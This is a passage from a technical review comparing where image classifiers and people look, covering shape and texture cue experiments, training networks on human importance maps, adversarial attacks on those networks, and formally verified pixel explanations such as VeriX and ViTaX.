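Burgert and colleagues avoided the choice by weakening one cue at a time and measuring how much accuracy remained. They used 50 ImageNet photographs from each of the same 16 categories. To disrupt overall shape, they cut a photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles. A 6 × 6 grid, with tiles about 37 pixels wide, also broke up local shape (the outlines of parts). They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people saw the pictures for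 200 milliseconds each and chose from a list of category names instead of icons. Each person saw only one version of any photograph.

The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each observer kept.

| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
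| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| DeiT | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
| CLIP (transformer) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The ordinary ResNet-50 lost the most accuracy when local shape, rather than texture, was removed. So did people, though they lost far less. Training alone made a large difference, since a ResNet-50 of the same design and size, trained with a modern recipe that includes heavier alteration of the training pictures, kept 61.8% of its accuracy, compared with 27.6% for the ordinary one. Among the newer designs, the transformers and ConvNeXt did well, but EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 (21.7%) remained about as dependent on local shape as the ordinary ResNet-50. CLIP came closest to people, perhaps because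 it learned from captions, as Burgert and colleagues suggest.

Texture still matters to the basic network, which lost about a fifth of its accuracy when the filter smoothed the texture, while people lost about 2%. The filter left roughly half of the texture in place by Burgert and colleagues' own measure, so the network's true dependence may be greater. They also acknowledge that modern training often hides or cuts out parts of pictures, which may prepare a network for shuffled tiles without making it see more as people do.

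A second experiment trained the same network design, ResNet-50, on different kinds of images. Networks trained on everyday photographs relied most on shape, while those trained on medical images relied more on colour and those trained on aerial and satellite images more on texture. The same design can therefore learn to rely on different cues, as this view predicts. Matching people may not always be desirable, since colour is a real diagnostic sign in stained tissue slides.

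### Differences between designs

Some of the mismatch may still depend on how a network is built. In *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of classifier, on labels alone, to identify bird species, read chest X-rays and recognise facial expressions, then compared their heatmaps with eye-tracking records. Convolutional networks had spread-out heatmaps that correlated well with gaze on general pictures, while transformers concentrated on small distinguishing details. Vision Mamba, which processes image patches in sequence, did well on the medical task, but on natural images its heatmaps overlapped almost fully with gaze by one measure and had almost no linear correlation with it. Each kind of network needed its own heatmap method, so some of these differences may come from the methods.

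Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi (2026) changed the design more radically in *EVA*, with a classifier that processes a picture through a short series of glimpses, each sharp in the centre and coarse around it. They trained it only to classify, yet the order and position of its glimpses resembled human eye movements. Adding a convolutional feature extractor raised accuracy but weakened this resemblance. Two further components, which steady and regulate where the next glimpse falls, restored most of the resemblance with little loss of accuracy.

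### Training on human importance maps

The most direct way to test this view is to train a network on what people find important. Linsley and colleagues had already done this in their original ClickMe work, adding the players' maps to the training of a network with a built-in attention layer. The network's match with the human maps rose from 62.96% to 87.62% of the level at which people agree with each other, and its accuracy improved.

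The neural harmonizer of Fel and colleagues extends the idea to any network that allows the calculation of gradients. During training, it computes the network's gradient map for each photograph and penalises the difference from the ClickMe map. The full loss is

L = λ₁ · Σᵢ ‖ z(Pᵢ(g(x)))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(φ))⁺ ‖₂ + L_CE(x, y) + λ₂ · Σⱼ θⱼ².

Here g(x) is the network's gradient map for the image x, and φ is the human map. Pᵢ shrinks a map to the i-th level of a pyramid, where each level is a blurred, smaller copy of the one before. The function z rescales a map to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and ⁺ sets every negative value to 0. L_CE is the usual classification loss, the last term discourages large weights θ, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

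To illustrate the first term, suppose an image is a strip of four pixels and people marked only the last, so φ = (0, 0, 0, 4). Its mean is 1 and its standard deviation √3, so rescaling and removing negative values gives (0, 0, 0, 1.73). A gradient map of (0, 0, 0, 400) gives the same result, because rescaling removes differences in magnitude, so the penalty is 0. A map of (0, 0, 4, 0), one pixel off, gives a penalty of 2.45 at full resolution. If the next level averages neighbouring pairs, however, both maps become (0, 2) and the penalty at that level is 0. A map of (4, 0, 0, 0), with its peak at the wrong end, is penalised at both levels. The pyramid therefore penalises small misplacements less than large ones.

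Fel and colleagues trained four networks this way. Only some of the ImageNet training photographs have ClickMe maps, so they applied the map penalty to those and the classification loss to all the photographs. They measured alignment on validation photographs. The alignment of ViT, a transformer, rose from 28.7% to 72.6% of the agreement between people, and its accuracy rose by 4%. VGG16 and ResNet-50 also improved in both alignment and accuracy. EfficientNetB0 matched people much better but gained little accuracy.

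*Adversarial Alignment* (Linsley, Feng and colleagues, 2023) lists results for 14 harmonized networks, including these four designs. A small ConvNeXt's alignment was between 71.1% and 74.5% whatever the strength of the penalty. For a small MaxViT, a tenfold stronger penalty raised alignment from 45.3% to 59.0% and lowered accuracy from 78.6% to 78.1%. None of the 14 was more than 78.6% accurate, well short of the best ordinary networks. The method therefore shows that networks of modest size can match people better without losing accuracy. Fel and colleagues did not try it on a model like CLIP because of the expense, and they suspect such a model might need more human maps.

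### Attacks on harmonized networks

If a harmonized network depends on the parts of an image that people use, an attacker should have to alter those parts to fool it. Linsley, Feng and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each from a different category. For each network and photograph, they searched for the smallest change that altered the network's answer. They measured the change's size as straight-line distance, and its location by its rank correlation with the ClickMe map.

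They first ran the test on 283 ordinary networks. Attacks had to make larger changes to images to fool more accurate networks (accuracy and size of change had a correlation of 0.70), but those changes fell less on the parts that people mark (−0.53). For the most accurate network, at 89.57%, the changes had a correlation of −0.15 with the human maps, so attacks tended to alter the background. For MixNet-L, at 78.98% accuracy, the correlation with the human maps was 0.38.

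Attacks on the harmonized networks matched the human maps better than attacks on any other network. A successful attack on a photograph of a monkey, for example, distorted its face and left the rest almost untouched. Harmonizing also made networks harder to fool, though less so than robust training did for a ResNet-50. The average change needed to fool the harmonized ResNet-50 was 14.69, compared with 23.95 for the robustly trained one, but the harmonized network was 14% more accurate on ordinary photographs.

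Each search used only three attack steps, so a more thorough search might find smaller changes. Linsley, Feng and colleagues also argue that an attack on a monkey's face would be easy to notice and would affect people the same way it affects the network. That is plausible for large changes, but a change isn't visible just because it is on the face.

### Tuning a transformer towards human gaze

More recent work adjusts networks that have already learned to classify. Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, started with Google's ViT-B/16 and 10,000 photographs from SALICON, a collection that approximates eye fixations with mouse clicks. The tuning changed only the weights that control attention between patches, about a third of the network, and left the rest as they were. The loss had two equally weighted parts:

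L = L_distill + L_KL.

L_distill penalises any change in the summary that the network's final layer uses to choose a label. L_KL measures the difference between the human fixation map and the network's attention map, which combines the attention weights of all its layers.

Knights also tuned a control network on shuffled maps, pairing each photograph with the fixations from another. This separates the effect of learning where people look in a particular picture from the effect of learning general habits, such as looking near the centre. On the 5,000 test photographs, the tuned network matched the human maps better than both the original and the control on all five measures. Knights then tested three known tendencies of human gaze. People look more at living things, prefer small objects to large ones, and concentrate their gaze, which gives lower entropy.

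| Measure | People | Original network | Shuffled control | Tuned network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra attention to living things | 0.077 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.029 |
| Extra attention to small objects | 0.030 | −0.007 | −0.0004 | 0.009 |
| Entropy of the map (bits) | 14.99 | 15.42 | 15.41 | 15.38 |

All three moved slightly towards the human values. Half of the gain for living things also appeared in the control, so that half did not depend on matching fixations to the right pictures. The clearest effect was on small objects. The original network slightly preferred large objects, and tuning reversed that preference.

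Tuning did not measurably reduce accuracy. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the results were 222 times more probable if accuracy had stayed the same than if it had changed. The evidence that accuracy had not changed was similarly strong for artificially corrupted photographs and for ObjectNet, a set that shows objects from unusual angles and against varied backgrounds.

The same approach failed on a ResNet-50. The model's correlation with the human maps fell from 0.39 to 0.11, and its accuracy from 80.3% to 68.7%. Knights attributes this to the lack of separate attention weights in convolutional networks. But the ResNet-50 run also used a different kind of heatmap, a much smaller weight for the human maps and a lower learning rate, so the architecture may not be the only cause. Fel and colleagues succeeded with a ResNet-50, which shows that convolutional networks can learn from human maps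 when the whole network trains on them.

Similar tuning works on models that answer questions about images. *Gaze-VLM* (2025) reports that with a penalty based on gaze, 68% of a model's ten most attended patches fell where people looked, up from 42%.

### Whether a network decides by its map

The main objection to all these methods is that they train the map, and a network could learn to produce a human-like map without deciding by it. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, prove that this is possible for gradient maps. A classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its logits. Suppose the logits are 3 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". Adding the same amount to both leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if the amount depends on the picture. It could be five times the brightness of a pixel on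 the cat's nose. The gradient of the "cat" logit at that pixel then rises by 5, and the nose lights up in the heatmap, but the network gives the same answers as before on every picture. In general, for any function h, the logits

f̃ᵢ(x) = fᵢ(x) + h(x)

give the same decisions as the original logits fᵢ(x), with a different gradient map. If the harmonizer computes its maps from logits, a network could reduce the penalty in this way and go on using the background.

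Two tests suggest that harmonized networks do more than this. Fel and colleagues gave them the task in which people had to spot animals when only some of the important pixels were visible. The harmonization loss did not train them for it, yet the harmonized ViT's accuracy rose with the number of visible pixels much as people's did, while the ordinary ViT used them less efficiently. The trick with the logits cannot explain this result, because it does not change the network's answers. The second test is the attacks, which follow the gradient of the classification loss. That gradient stays the same when every logit shifts by the same amount, so the trick could not have moved the attacks onto the monkey's face.

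Neither test shows that a harmonized network has stopped using the background. The first shows that the network can classify an image from the marked pixels when the rest is hidden, and the second covers only small changes to a complete picture. Adding noise to the background, as Moayeri and colleagues did with ordinary networks, would test this more directly.

The objection is harder to answer for gaze tuning. Knights replies that the loss had no term for living things or small objects, and that copying could not explain why the preference for large objects reversed completely. But the fixation maps already contain people's preference for small objects, so a network that learned only to imitate them could show the same reversal. The distillation term also keeps the information behind each decision close to what it was before tuning. If the tuned network depended more on objects and less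 on their surroundings, one might expect it to do better on ObjectNet, where backgrounds help less, but its accuracy there stayed the same.

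## The view that reliance has to be proved, and how sets of pixels are certified

Heatmaps and noise tests cannot rule out that some untried change to a region would alter the network's answer. Researchers in formal explainable AI, which *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) describes as the study of explanations with provable guarantees, hold that neither is enough to show that a group of pixels does not matter. That claim is about every possible change to those pixels, so they want a theorem that covers all of them.

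### The case against relying on heatmaps

*From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) states that most methods for explaining a model's predictions offer no guarantee of rigour. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) argues that explanations should come with the strongest guarantees available where a model's decisions affect people. *VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) gives the example of a program that diagnoses skin disease and might explain a diagnosis by listing only the marks on the patient's skin, such as plaques and ulcers. If patients with similar marks but different skin tones get different diagnoses, that explanation is wrong and hides the bias from the doctor.

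Reliance is hard to establish partly because inputs act together. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, use a classifier that takes two whole numbers and answers 1 unless both are zero or below. For the input (3, 2), the answer is 1, and it stays 1 if only one of the numbers changes, whatever its new value. A heatmap made by changing one input at a time would therefore give both numbers a score of zero, as if the classifier ignored them. Yet setting both to −1 changes the answer.

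Shapley values, a popular way of dealing with joint effects, score a feature by its average contribution across all combinations of the other features. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) presents classifiers for which even the exact values mislead, giving zero to a feature that matters to the answer and a non-zero score to one that doesn't. The examples prove that such errors are possible but don't show how often they occur with photographs.

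*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) sets a weaker requirement. It concludes that nobody can deduce anything from current methods for explaining single predictions unless the developer vouches that the model's decision function is simple or that the explanation stays stable for similar inputs. It considers these methods unsuitable for audits under the EU's AI Act, but leaves open whether additional information could make them suitable.

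### Explanations by abduction

The proofs grew out of work in logic on abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to facts that would account for it. Ignatiev and colleagues treat the network's answer as the observation and the input values as the candidate facts. They rewrite the network as a list of constraints, with a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU that records whether its input is negative. Then they pick some features and add constraints that fix those features at their current values and require a different answer. A program called a solver searches for an input that satisfies every constraint. If none exists, the fixed features are sufficient for the answer.

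An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient if any element were removed. In the example with two whole numbers, "the first number is 3" is one such explanation and "the second number is 2" is another.

An abductive explanation must hold whatever values the other features take, so its guarantee is very strong, but the set of features it contains is often large. Ignatiev and colleagues trained networks with a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 units to tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 1 and 3. The explanations contained 64% of the 784 pixels on average, and each took about 53 seconds to compute. Since most of a digit image is blank, a set that large does little to show what distinguishes the digit. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025), which prefers explanations built on a theory of causation, adds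 that logic-based methods usually need strong assumptions, such as linearity, to be practical to compute.

La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, ran into the size problem with text, where the features are words. If the words outside the explanation could change without limit, most explanations would consist of the entire text, so La Malfa and colleagues limited how far each word's numerical representation could move. The limit has to be tight to help. For one ten-word film review, the smallest explanation already contained all ten words at a limit of ε = 0.1.

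### The definition for images

Wu, Wu and Barrett applied the same limit to images. Split the pixels of an image x into a set K, which keeps its values, and the set V of all the others. K is a robust explanation of the answer f(x) if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ that agrees with x on K and has |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for each pixel i in V.

The pixels in V may all change at the same time. If K is empty, the certificate is the ordinary uniform one. For a network that outputs a number instead of a label, the definition allows the output to change by a small amount δ.

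The whole image always satisfies this definition, because it leaves no pixels free to change, so a useful explanation must also be minimal. K is minimal if removing any single pixel from it breaks the guarantee. That is, for every pixel j in K, some image x′ that differs from x only in j and V, by at most ε per pixel, gets a different answer. Wu, Wu and Barrett call such a set "optimal", although a completely different set might give the same guarantee with fewer pixels.

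An example adapted from Huang and Marques-Silva shows how the limit can shrink an explanation. A classifier takes three numbers and outputs 1 if x₁ lies strictly between 0 and 2 and 4x₁ is at least x₂ + x₃, and 0 otherwise. For the input (1, 1, 1) the output is 1. If the numbers can change without limit, the explanation has to include all three, because a large enough change to any one of them flips the output. If each number can change by at most 1, x₁ alone is a robust explanation, because with x₁ fixed at 1, x₂ + x₃ is at most 4, which equals 4x₁. This explanation is also minimal, because lowering x₁ to 0 flips the output.

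The same kind of proof can address the backgrounds that the noise tests probed. The duck's pixels are held fixed, every other pixel may vary within ε, and a verifier tries to prove that the label stays "drake". If it succeeds, no change of that size to the water can alter the label, which no number of noisy copies could establish. La Malfa and colleagues define bias in the same way, calling a decision biased if some allowed change to protected features alone, such as the director's name in a film review, alters it.

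### Freeing one pixel at a time

VeriX, the program by Wu, Wu and Barrett, finds a minimal robust explanation with a deletion algorithm similar to one that Ignatiev and colleagues had used for abductive explanations. It starts with every pixel fixed. For each pixel in turn, it runs a verifier to check whether the answer is certain to stay the same when that pixel and all the pixels freed so far vary within ε. If the verifier finds a proof, VeriX frees the pixel. If it finds a counterexample, the pixel stays fixed for good.

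Wu, Wu and Barrett illustrate this on an image with nine pixels:

| Pixel tested | Pixels that may vary | Verifier's result | Pixels kept so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | proof | none |
| 2 | 1, 2 | proof | none |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | proof | none |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | counterexample | 4 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | counterexample | 4, 5 |
| 6 | 1, 2, 3, 6 | proof | 4, 5 |
| 7 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 | proof | 4, 5 |
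| 8 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8 | counterexample | 4, 5, 8 |
| 9 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 9 | proof | 4, 5, 8 |

The explanation is {4, 5, 8}. While these three pixels keep their values, no change within ε to the other six can alter the answer.

Each pixel needs to be tested only once. Pixel 4 failed when only pixels 1 to 3 were free. Freeing pixels 6, 7 and 9 later does not rule out the counterexample, so testing pixel 4 again would give the same result. The number of tests therefore equals the number of pixels, 784 for a handwritten digit. Each test can involve several proofs, since the verifier has to rule out every other label.

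The example tests pixels from the top left to the bottom right, but VeriX starts with the pixels that affect the network's score least. It finds them by deleting or inverting each pixel on its own and measuring how much the score changes. The order matters because a different one can end in a different minimal set. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) speeds up the search by testing pixels in batches. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) uses the fact that successive tests differ only in which pixels are fixed.

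### What depends on the verifier

Huang and Marques-Silva show that, under a few conditions, any tool that finds adversarial examples can check whether the label stays the same whatever values the free features take, so progress in certifying robustness directly benefits formal explanations. But *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026), which uses the same test, notes that the problem is NP-hard in general, meaning no known method solves every case quickly.

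The guarantee needs only a sound verifier, because VeriX frees a pixel only after a proof that covers that pixel and all the previously freed ones varying together. In the example, the proof at pixel 9 covers pixels 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 9 varying together while 4, 5 and 8 stay fixed, which is what the definition of a robust explanation requires.

Minimality also requires a complete verifier. Suppose the verifier had reached no conclusion about pixel 5 instead of finding a counterexample. VeriX would still have to keep pixel 5 fixed, because freeing it without a proof would void the guarantee. The explanation would remain valid, but it might include pixel 5 only because the verifier was too weak to prove that the pixel could be freed.

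Wu, Wu and Barrett measured this effect by replacing their complete verifier, Marabou, with DeepPoly, which computes bounds without splitting into cases. The average explanation of a handwritten digit grew from 180.6 to 330.8 pixels. For traffic signs it grew only from 357.0 to 385.2, probably because ε was ten times smaller and bounds alone settled most tests. Fixing a pixel is therefore evidence that the network depends on it only if the verifier found a counterexample. Marabou could also leave a test undecided, because each test had a 300-second limit.

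### Counterexamples and the smallest explanation

A complete verifier produces a counterexample, an adversarial example within ε, for each pixel in the explanation without extra computation. The counterexample for pixel 4 may change pixels 1, 2 and 3 as well, but it has to change pixel 4, because the verifier had already proved that changing only the first three does not change the label. The counterexample also shows which wrong label the network gives. Wu, Wu and Barrett coloured the explanation pixels for a handwritten 1 according to whether the network labelled the counterexample an 8, a 5 or a 2.

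For each adversarial example within ε, a robust explanation must contain at least one of the changed pixels. Otherwise those pixels would all be free, and the adversarial example would contradict the proof. Huang and Marques-Silva prove a more exact version, that the minimal robust explanations are precisely the minimal sets that share a pixel with every set whose change can flip the answer.

Ignatiev and colleagues use this to find the smallest explanation. Their method collects counterexamples, chooses the smallest set of features that includes at least one feature changed in each counterexample, and tests whether that set is sufficient. If it isn't, the solver returns a new counterexample, and the search continues. For the whole numbers (3, 2), the first candidate is the empty set, and the counterexample changes both numbers. The next candidate is one of the two numbers, which is sufficient.

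The number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of features. On the digits, the search did not find a smallest explanation within an hour. It also failed to finish on three of twelve small data sets with 9 to 32 features. On the others, the smallest explanations were usually only a little smaller than the minimal ones, so Ignatiev and colleagues recommend settling for minimal sets.

### Results on digits and traffic signs

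Wu, Wu and Barrett tested VeriX on MNIST digits and on the ten most common classes of GTSRB, a collection of traffic sign photographs. The networks were small. The digit network had two hidden layers of ten units each and was 92.26% accurate, and the sign network was convolutional and 93.83% accurate. Pixels could change by up to 5% of the brightness range on digits and 0.5% on signs.

The VeriX paper compares its method with LIME and Anchors, two widely used methods that rely on sampling. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around the image. Anchors divides the image into segments and looks for a few segments that almost always preserve the network's answer when the rest of the image changes.

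| Method | Pixels per digit | Seconds per digit | Pixels per sign | Seconds per sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | 180.6 | 174.77 | 357.0 | 853.91 |
| Anchors | 494.9 | 13.46 | 557.7 | 26.15 |
| LIME | 432.8 | 9.03 | 452.9 | 7.85 |

VeriX took three minutes on a digit and kept about 23% of its pixels, and took fourteen minutes on a sign and kept 35%. Its sets are smaller than those from Anchors partly because they only have to withstand small changes to the pixels left out, while Anchors' sets are meant to withstand large ones.

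To test the Anchors explanations, Wu, Wu and Barrett pasted the chosen segments over other images from the same collection and ran the network again. An explanation passed if the network's answer never changed. They did this for 100 digits and 100 signs.

| Images pasted under each explanation | Digits that passed | Signs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85 | 72 |
| 100 | 52 | 23 |
| 500 | 40 | 16 |
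| 1,000 | 37 | 15 |

In one case, the segments of a "keep right" sign on a new background became "yield" with 99.92% confidence.

The bottom row is a harsh test for explanations that are only supposed to hold "almost always". An explanation that held in 99.9% of cases would survive a thousand independent pastes only 37% of the time. But the explanations for 15 digits and 28 signs failed within the first ten pastes, which is hard to excuse.

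Wu, Wu and Barrett list VeriX as 100% robust in the same comparison, but that figure is based on the theorem, and they did not run the pasting test on VeriX. The guarantee covers changes of about 13 of the 256 brightness steps on digits and little more than one step on signs, while a pasted image can change a pixel from black to white. The comparison therefore shows that Anchors explanations often fail the pasting test, but not that VeriX explanations would pass it.

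Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, ran a similar test on VeriX. They replaced everything outside the explanation with pixels from images of one other class. With VeriX explanations, the classifier's answer did not change to that class in 99% of trials on digits and 93% on signs, compared with 94% and 56% for their adapted version of Anchors. However, the VeriX sets in this test were much larger, with 472 features for a digit, so well over half of each digit image stayed in place.

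A verifier can also check the explanations that heuristic methods produce against the formal definition. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) reports that at most 25% of the explanations from Anchors and from SIS, another sampling-based method, were sufficient.

The size of a verified explanation can also help to flag doubtful answers. For a digit network with ordinary training, Wu, Li and colleagues found that explanations averaged 177 pixels when the network was right and 399 when it was wrong, excluding images whose answer no change within ε could alter. Wrong answers probably tend to have smaller margins, so fewer pixels can vary without changing the answer. A simple classifier using explanation size and the network's confidence separated right from wrong answers with 82% accuracy on digits and 73% on signs, where guessing would give 50%.

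### How the proved sets compare with human intuition

On traffic signs, VeriX's explanations look much like what a person would point to. They contain the arrow in "keep right" and the number in "50 mph", and leave out the area around the sign. For "road work" and "no passing", which have dark symbols on white, VeriX kept the white area inside the sign.

The match is poorer on digits. A person asked what makes a figure a 2 would mark the stroke. VeriX kept much of the stroke, including the bottom, without which the network might classify the digit as a 7. But it also kept black pixels on the left and in the middle, where white pixels could make the digit a 0 or a 3. Ignatiev and colleagues had found the same thing in their explanations of the digit 1. The shape of a 1 often fits inside the shape of a 3, so some of the pixels around it have to stay black to rule out the 3.

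Wu, Wu and Barrett found another example in a network that estimates how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centre line. The explanations followed the painted lines, as expected, but also included the bare tarmac at the bottom centre of the picture. The network has to take into account that there is no line there.

Scoring these sets against the strokes that people paint would count the blank areas as a mismatch. That would be a little unfair, since a person would also read the digit differently if someone filled in the gaps. Heatmaps can easily miss such areas. For instance, a method that deletes pixels by turning them black cannot measure the effect of a pixel that is already black, which is why VeriX inverts pixels on digits when it decides the order in which to check them.

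There is still little evidence that the explanations match human intuition. Wu, Wu and Barrett judged the match by eye on a few images and did not record which pixels people would mark. Network design also affects the explanations, which were scattered over the background for fully connected digit networks and more compact for convolutional ones. The signs also had a much smaller ε than the digits, so the neater sign explanations can't be attributed to the convolutional network alone.

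### Proofs about one dangerous mistake

VeriX treats all wrong answers alike, but for a car, mistaking a "Stop" sign for "60 kph" is far worse than mistaking it for "No Passing". Wang and colleagues describe a network for which "No Passing" is the easiest mistake to provoke. That label then largely determines which pixels VeriX has to keep, so the explanation reveals little about the "60 kph" mistake.

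Their program, ViTaX, takes an image with label y and a target label t that the user considers dangerous. It computes the gradient of the score for t and ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect it. Then it looks for the largest group at the top of the ranking for which

lowest possible score of y > highest possible score of t,

while the pixels in the group vary within ε and all the others stay fixed. Adding pixels can only make the condition harder to meet, so ViTaX can find the limit by repeated halving. In an example with 16 pixels, the proof fails for the top 16 and the top 8, succeeds for the top 4, fails for the top 6 and succeeds for the top 5. The result is a group of five. For the "Stop" sign, the guarantee would read: even if these five pixels change by up to ε, the network will not prefer "60 kph".

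VeriX's guarantee fixes the pixels in its explanation and lets the rest vary, while ViTaX's does the reverse. A small set is therefore a strong result for VeriX, because most of the image can change, but a weak one for ViTaX, because the proof fails after only a few pixels are allowed to vary. Wang and colleagues nevertheless list the sizes side by side, 121 features against 472 on digits and 31 against 765 on signs, and count the lower number as better. They interpret a small set as a sign that the network's weakness lies in a few pixels, but it could equally mean that the network is easy to fool.

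ViTaX is much faster than VeriX, taking 12 seconds per digit against 700 and 47 seconds per sign against 1,536, because its guarantee is narrower. The guarantee does not cover changes to pixels outside the group, and by default it does not exclude a third label, so a change that turned "Stop" into "No Passing" would not violate it. Wang and colleagues also report that a worst-case change to the pixels ViTaX selects pushes the network further towards the target than one to the pixels VeriX selects, with 0.56 against 0.16 on digits. This measure favours ViTaX because VeriX selects its pixels without any target.

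The regions ViTaX highlights look sensible, but their location is no better guaranteed than that of an ordinary gradient heatmap. The gradient ranks the pixels, and the proof only determines how far down the ranking the group extends. For a "straight ahead" sign with "turn right" as the target, ViTaX marked the side of the arrow's shaft where the other arrowhead would be. For a handwritten 4 with target 9, it marked the gap at the top that a pen stroke would close.

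## Certifying how much, or how many, pixels may change

A robust explanation sorts pixels into those that must keep their values and those that may vary within ε, so a pixel that the network barely responds to can end up in the same group as one that almost flips the answer. Some certificates instead give the amount each pixel or region can change before the answer is no longer guaranteed. Others give the number of pixels an attacker can overwrite completely without changing the answer.

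### A separate limit for each pixel

Liu and colleagues give each pixel i its own limit εᵢ, so the safe region is a box around the picture with side length 2εᵢ for pixel i. Every picture has many safe boxes, because a tighter limit on one pixel leaves room for a looser one on another. They look for the box with the largest volume, which means maximizing the product ε₁ · ε₂ · … · εₙ.

The two-pixel classifier from earlier has a score of 4x₁ + x₂ − 3, which gives a margin of 1 at the input (0.875, 0.5). If the pixels change by at most ε₁ and ε₂, the answer stays A as long as 4ε₁ + ε₂ is below 1. The uniform limit of 0.2 gives a safe square with an area of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Unequal limits can give a larger area. Cutting ε₁ by 0.01 frees enough margin to raise ε₂ by 0.04, which increases the area to 0.38 × 0.48 = 0.1824. The area is largest when each pixel uses half of the margin, at ε₁ = 0.125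 and ε₂ = 0.5, where it reaches 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. The second pixel can then take any value from black to white, while the first can move by only an eighth of the brightness range.

For any classifier that computes a single weighted sum, this rule gives each pixel a limit inversely proportional to its weight, so a pixel with four times the weight gets a quarter of the limit.

The rectangle has a larger area than the square, but it leaves out some pictures that the square includes. For example, the picture (0.7, 0.4) is inside the square but outside the rectangle, because its first pixel has moved by 0.175. The limits apply only when both pixels may change. If the second pixel keeps its value, the first can move by any amount below 0.25.

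### Searching for the largest box

A uniform certificate has one unknown, so a program can find the largest safe ε by repeated halving. The box for a handwritten digit has 784 unknowns, and the program needs to know which limits to raise and which to lower. Liu and colleagues therefore use interval and straight-line bounds, whose gradient with respect to the limits is easy to compute. For each wrong class j, the program calculates

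vⱼ = (lowest possible score of the right class) − (highest possible score of class j) − δ,

where δ is a tiny positive constant. The certificate holds if no vⱼ is negative.

The augmented Lagrangian method turns this condition into a penalty. In each round, the program adjusts the limits by gradient descent to minimise

−Σᵢ log εᵢ + Σⱼ [ λⱼ(vⱼ − yⱼ) + (ρ/2)(vⱼ − yⱼ)² ].

The first sum falls as the box grows, since the logarithm turns the product of the limits into a sum. The second sum penalises negative values of vⱼ. The program sets yⱼ to the larger of 0 and vⱼ + λⱼ/ρ, which removes the penalty for classes with margin to spare. After each round it adds ρ(vⱼ − yⱼ) to λⱼ, so a class that keeps violating the condition gets more weight in the next round.

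The box at the end of the search may still be slightly too large, so the program shrinks every limit by 1% at a time until no vⱼ is negative. This last check guarantees soundness even if the search goes badly, though the box will then be smaller than it could have been.

### Gains for ordinary and robustly trained networks

Liu and colleagues compared their boxes with uniform certificates that used the same bounds. They report the geometric mean of the limits, which is the n-th root of their product. In the two-pixel example, it is 0.25 for the box and 0.2 for the square, a ratio of 1.25. Pixel values in these experiments run from −1 to 1, so 0.01 is a little more than one of the 256 brightness steps. The robust networks were adversarially trained with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. All the networks are fully connected with three hidden layers.

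| Pictures and units per layer | Training | Uniform limit | Non-uniform limit (mean) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 | ordinary | 0.0295 | 0.0349 | 1.18 |
| MNIST, 100 | robust | 0.0692 | 0.1678 | 2.42 |
| MNIST, 300 | ordinary | 0.0309 | 0.0350 | 1.13 |
| MNIST, 300 | robust | 0.0507 | 0.1404 | 2.77 |
| MNIST, 500 | ordinary | 0.0319 | 0.0360 | 1.13 |
| MNIST, 500 | robust | 0.0436 | 0.1167 | 2.68 |
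| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), 1,024 | ordinary | 0.0134 | 0.0141 | 1.05 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), 1,024 | robust | 0.0208 | 0.0306 | 1.47 |
| SVHN (house numbers), 1,024 | ordinary | 0.0022 | 0.0072 | 3.27 |
| SVHN (house numbers), 1,024 | robust | 0.0054 | 0.0281 | 5.20 |

On MNIST, giving each pixel its own limit instead of a uniform one raises the mean limit by 13% to 18% for ordinary networks and more than doubles it for robust ones. The ordinary SVHN network has a high ratio of mean non-uniform limit to uniform limit, but its uniform limit is only about a quarter of one brightness step and its mean non-uniform limit is just under one step. Neither certificate allows a typical pixel to change by an amount that an ordinary image file could record.

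In one digit picture, some of the robust network's limits reached 0.4, four times the largest change used in its training. Liu and colleagues infer that robust networks ignore irrelevant pixels and so rely on fewer pixels. The figures fit that inference, but a limit measures only what the program can prove. The bounds may be looser for one network than for another, so part of the difference between the networks' limits could come from the method of proof.

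### Maps of the limits

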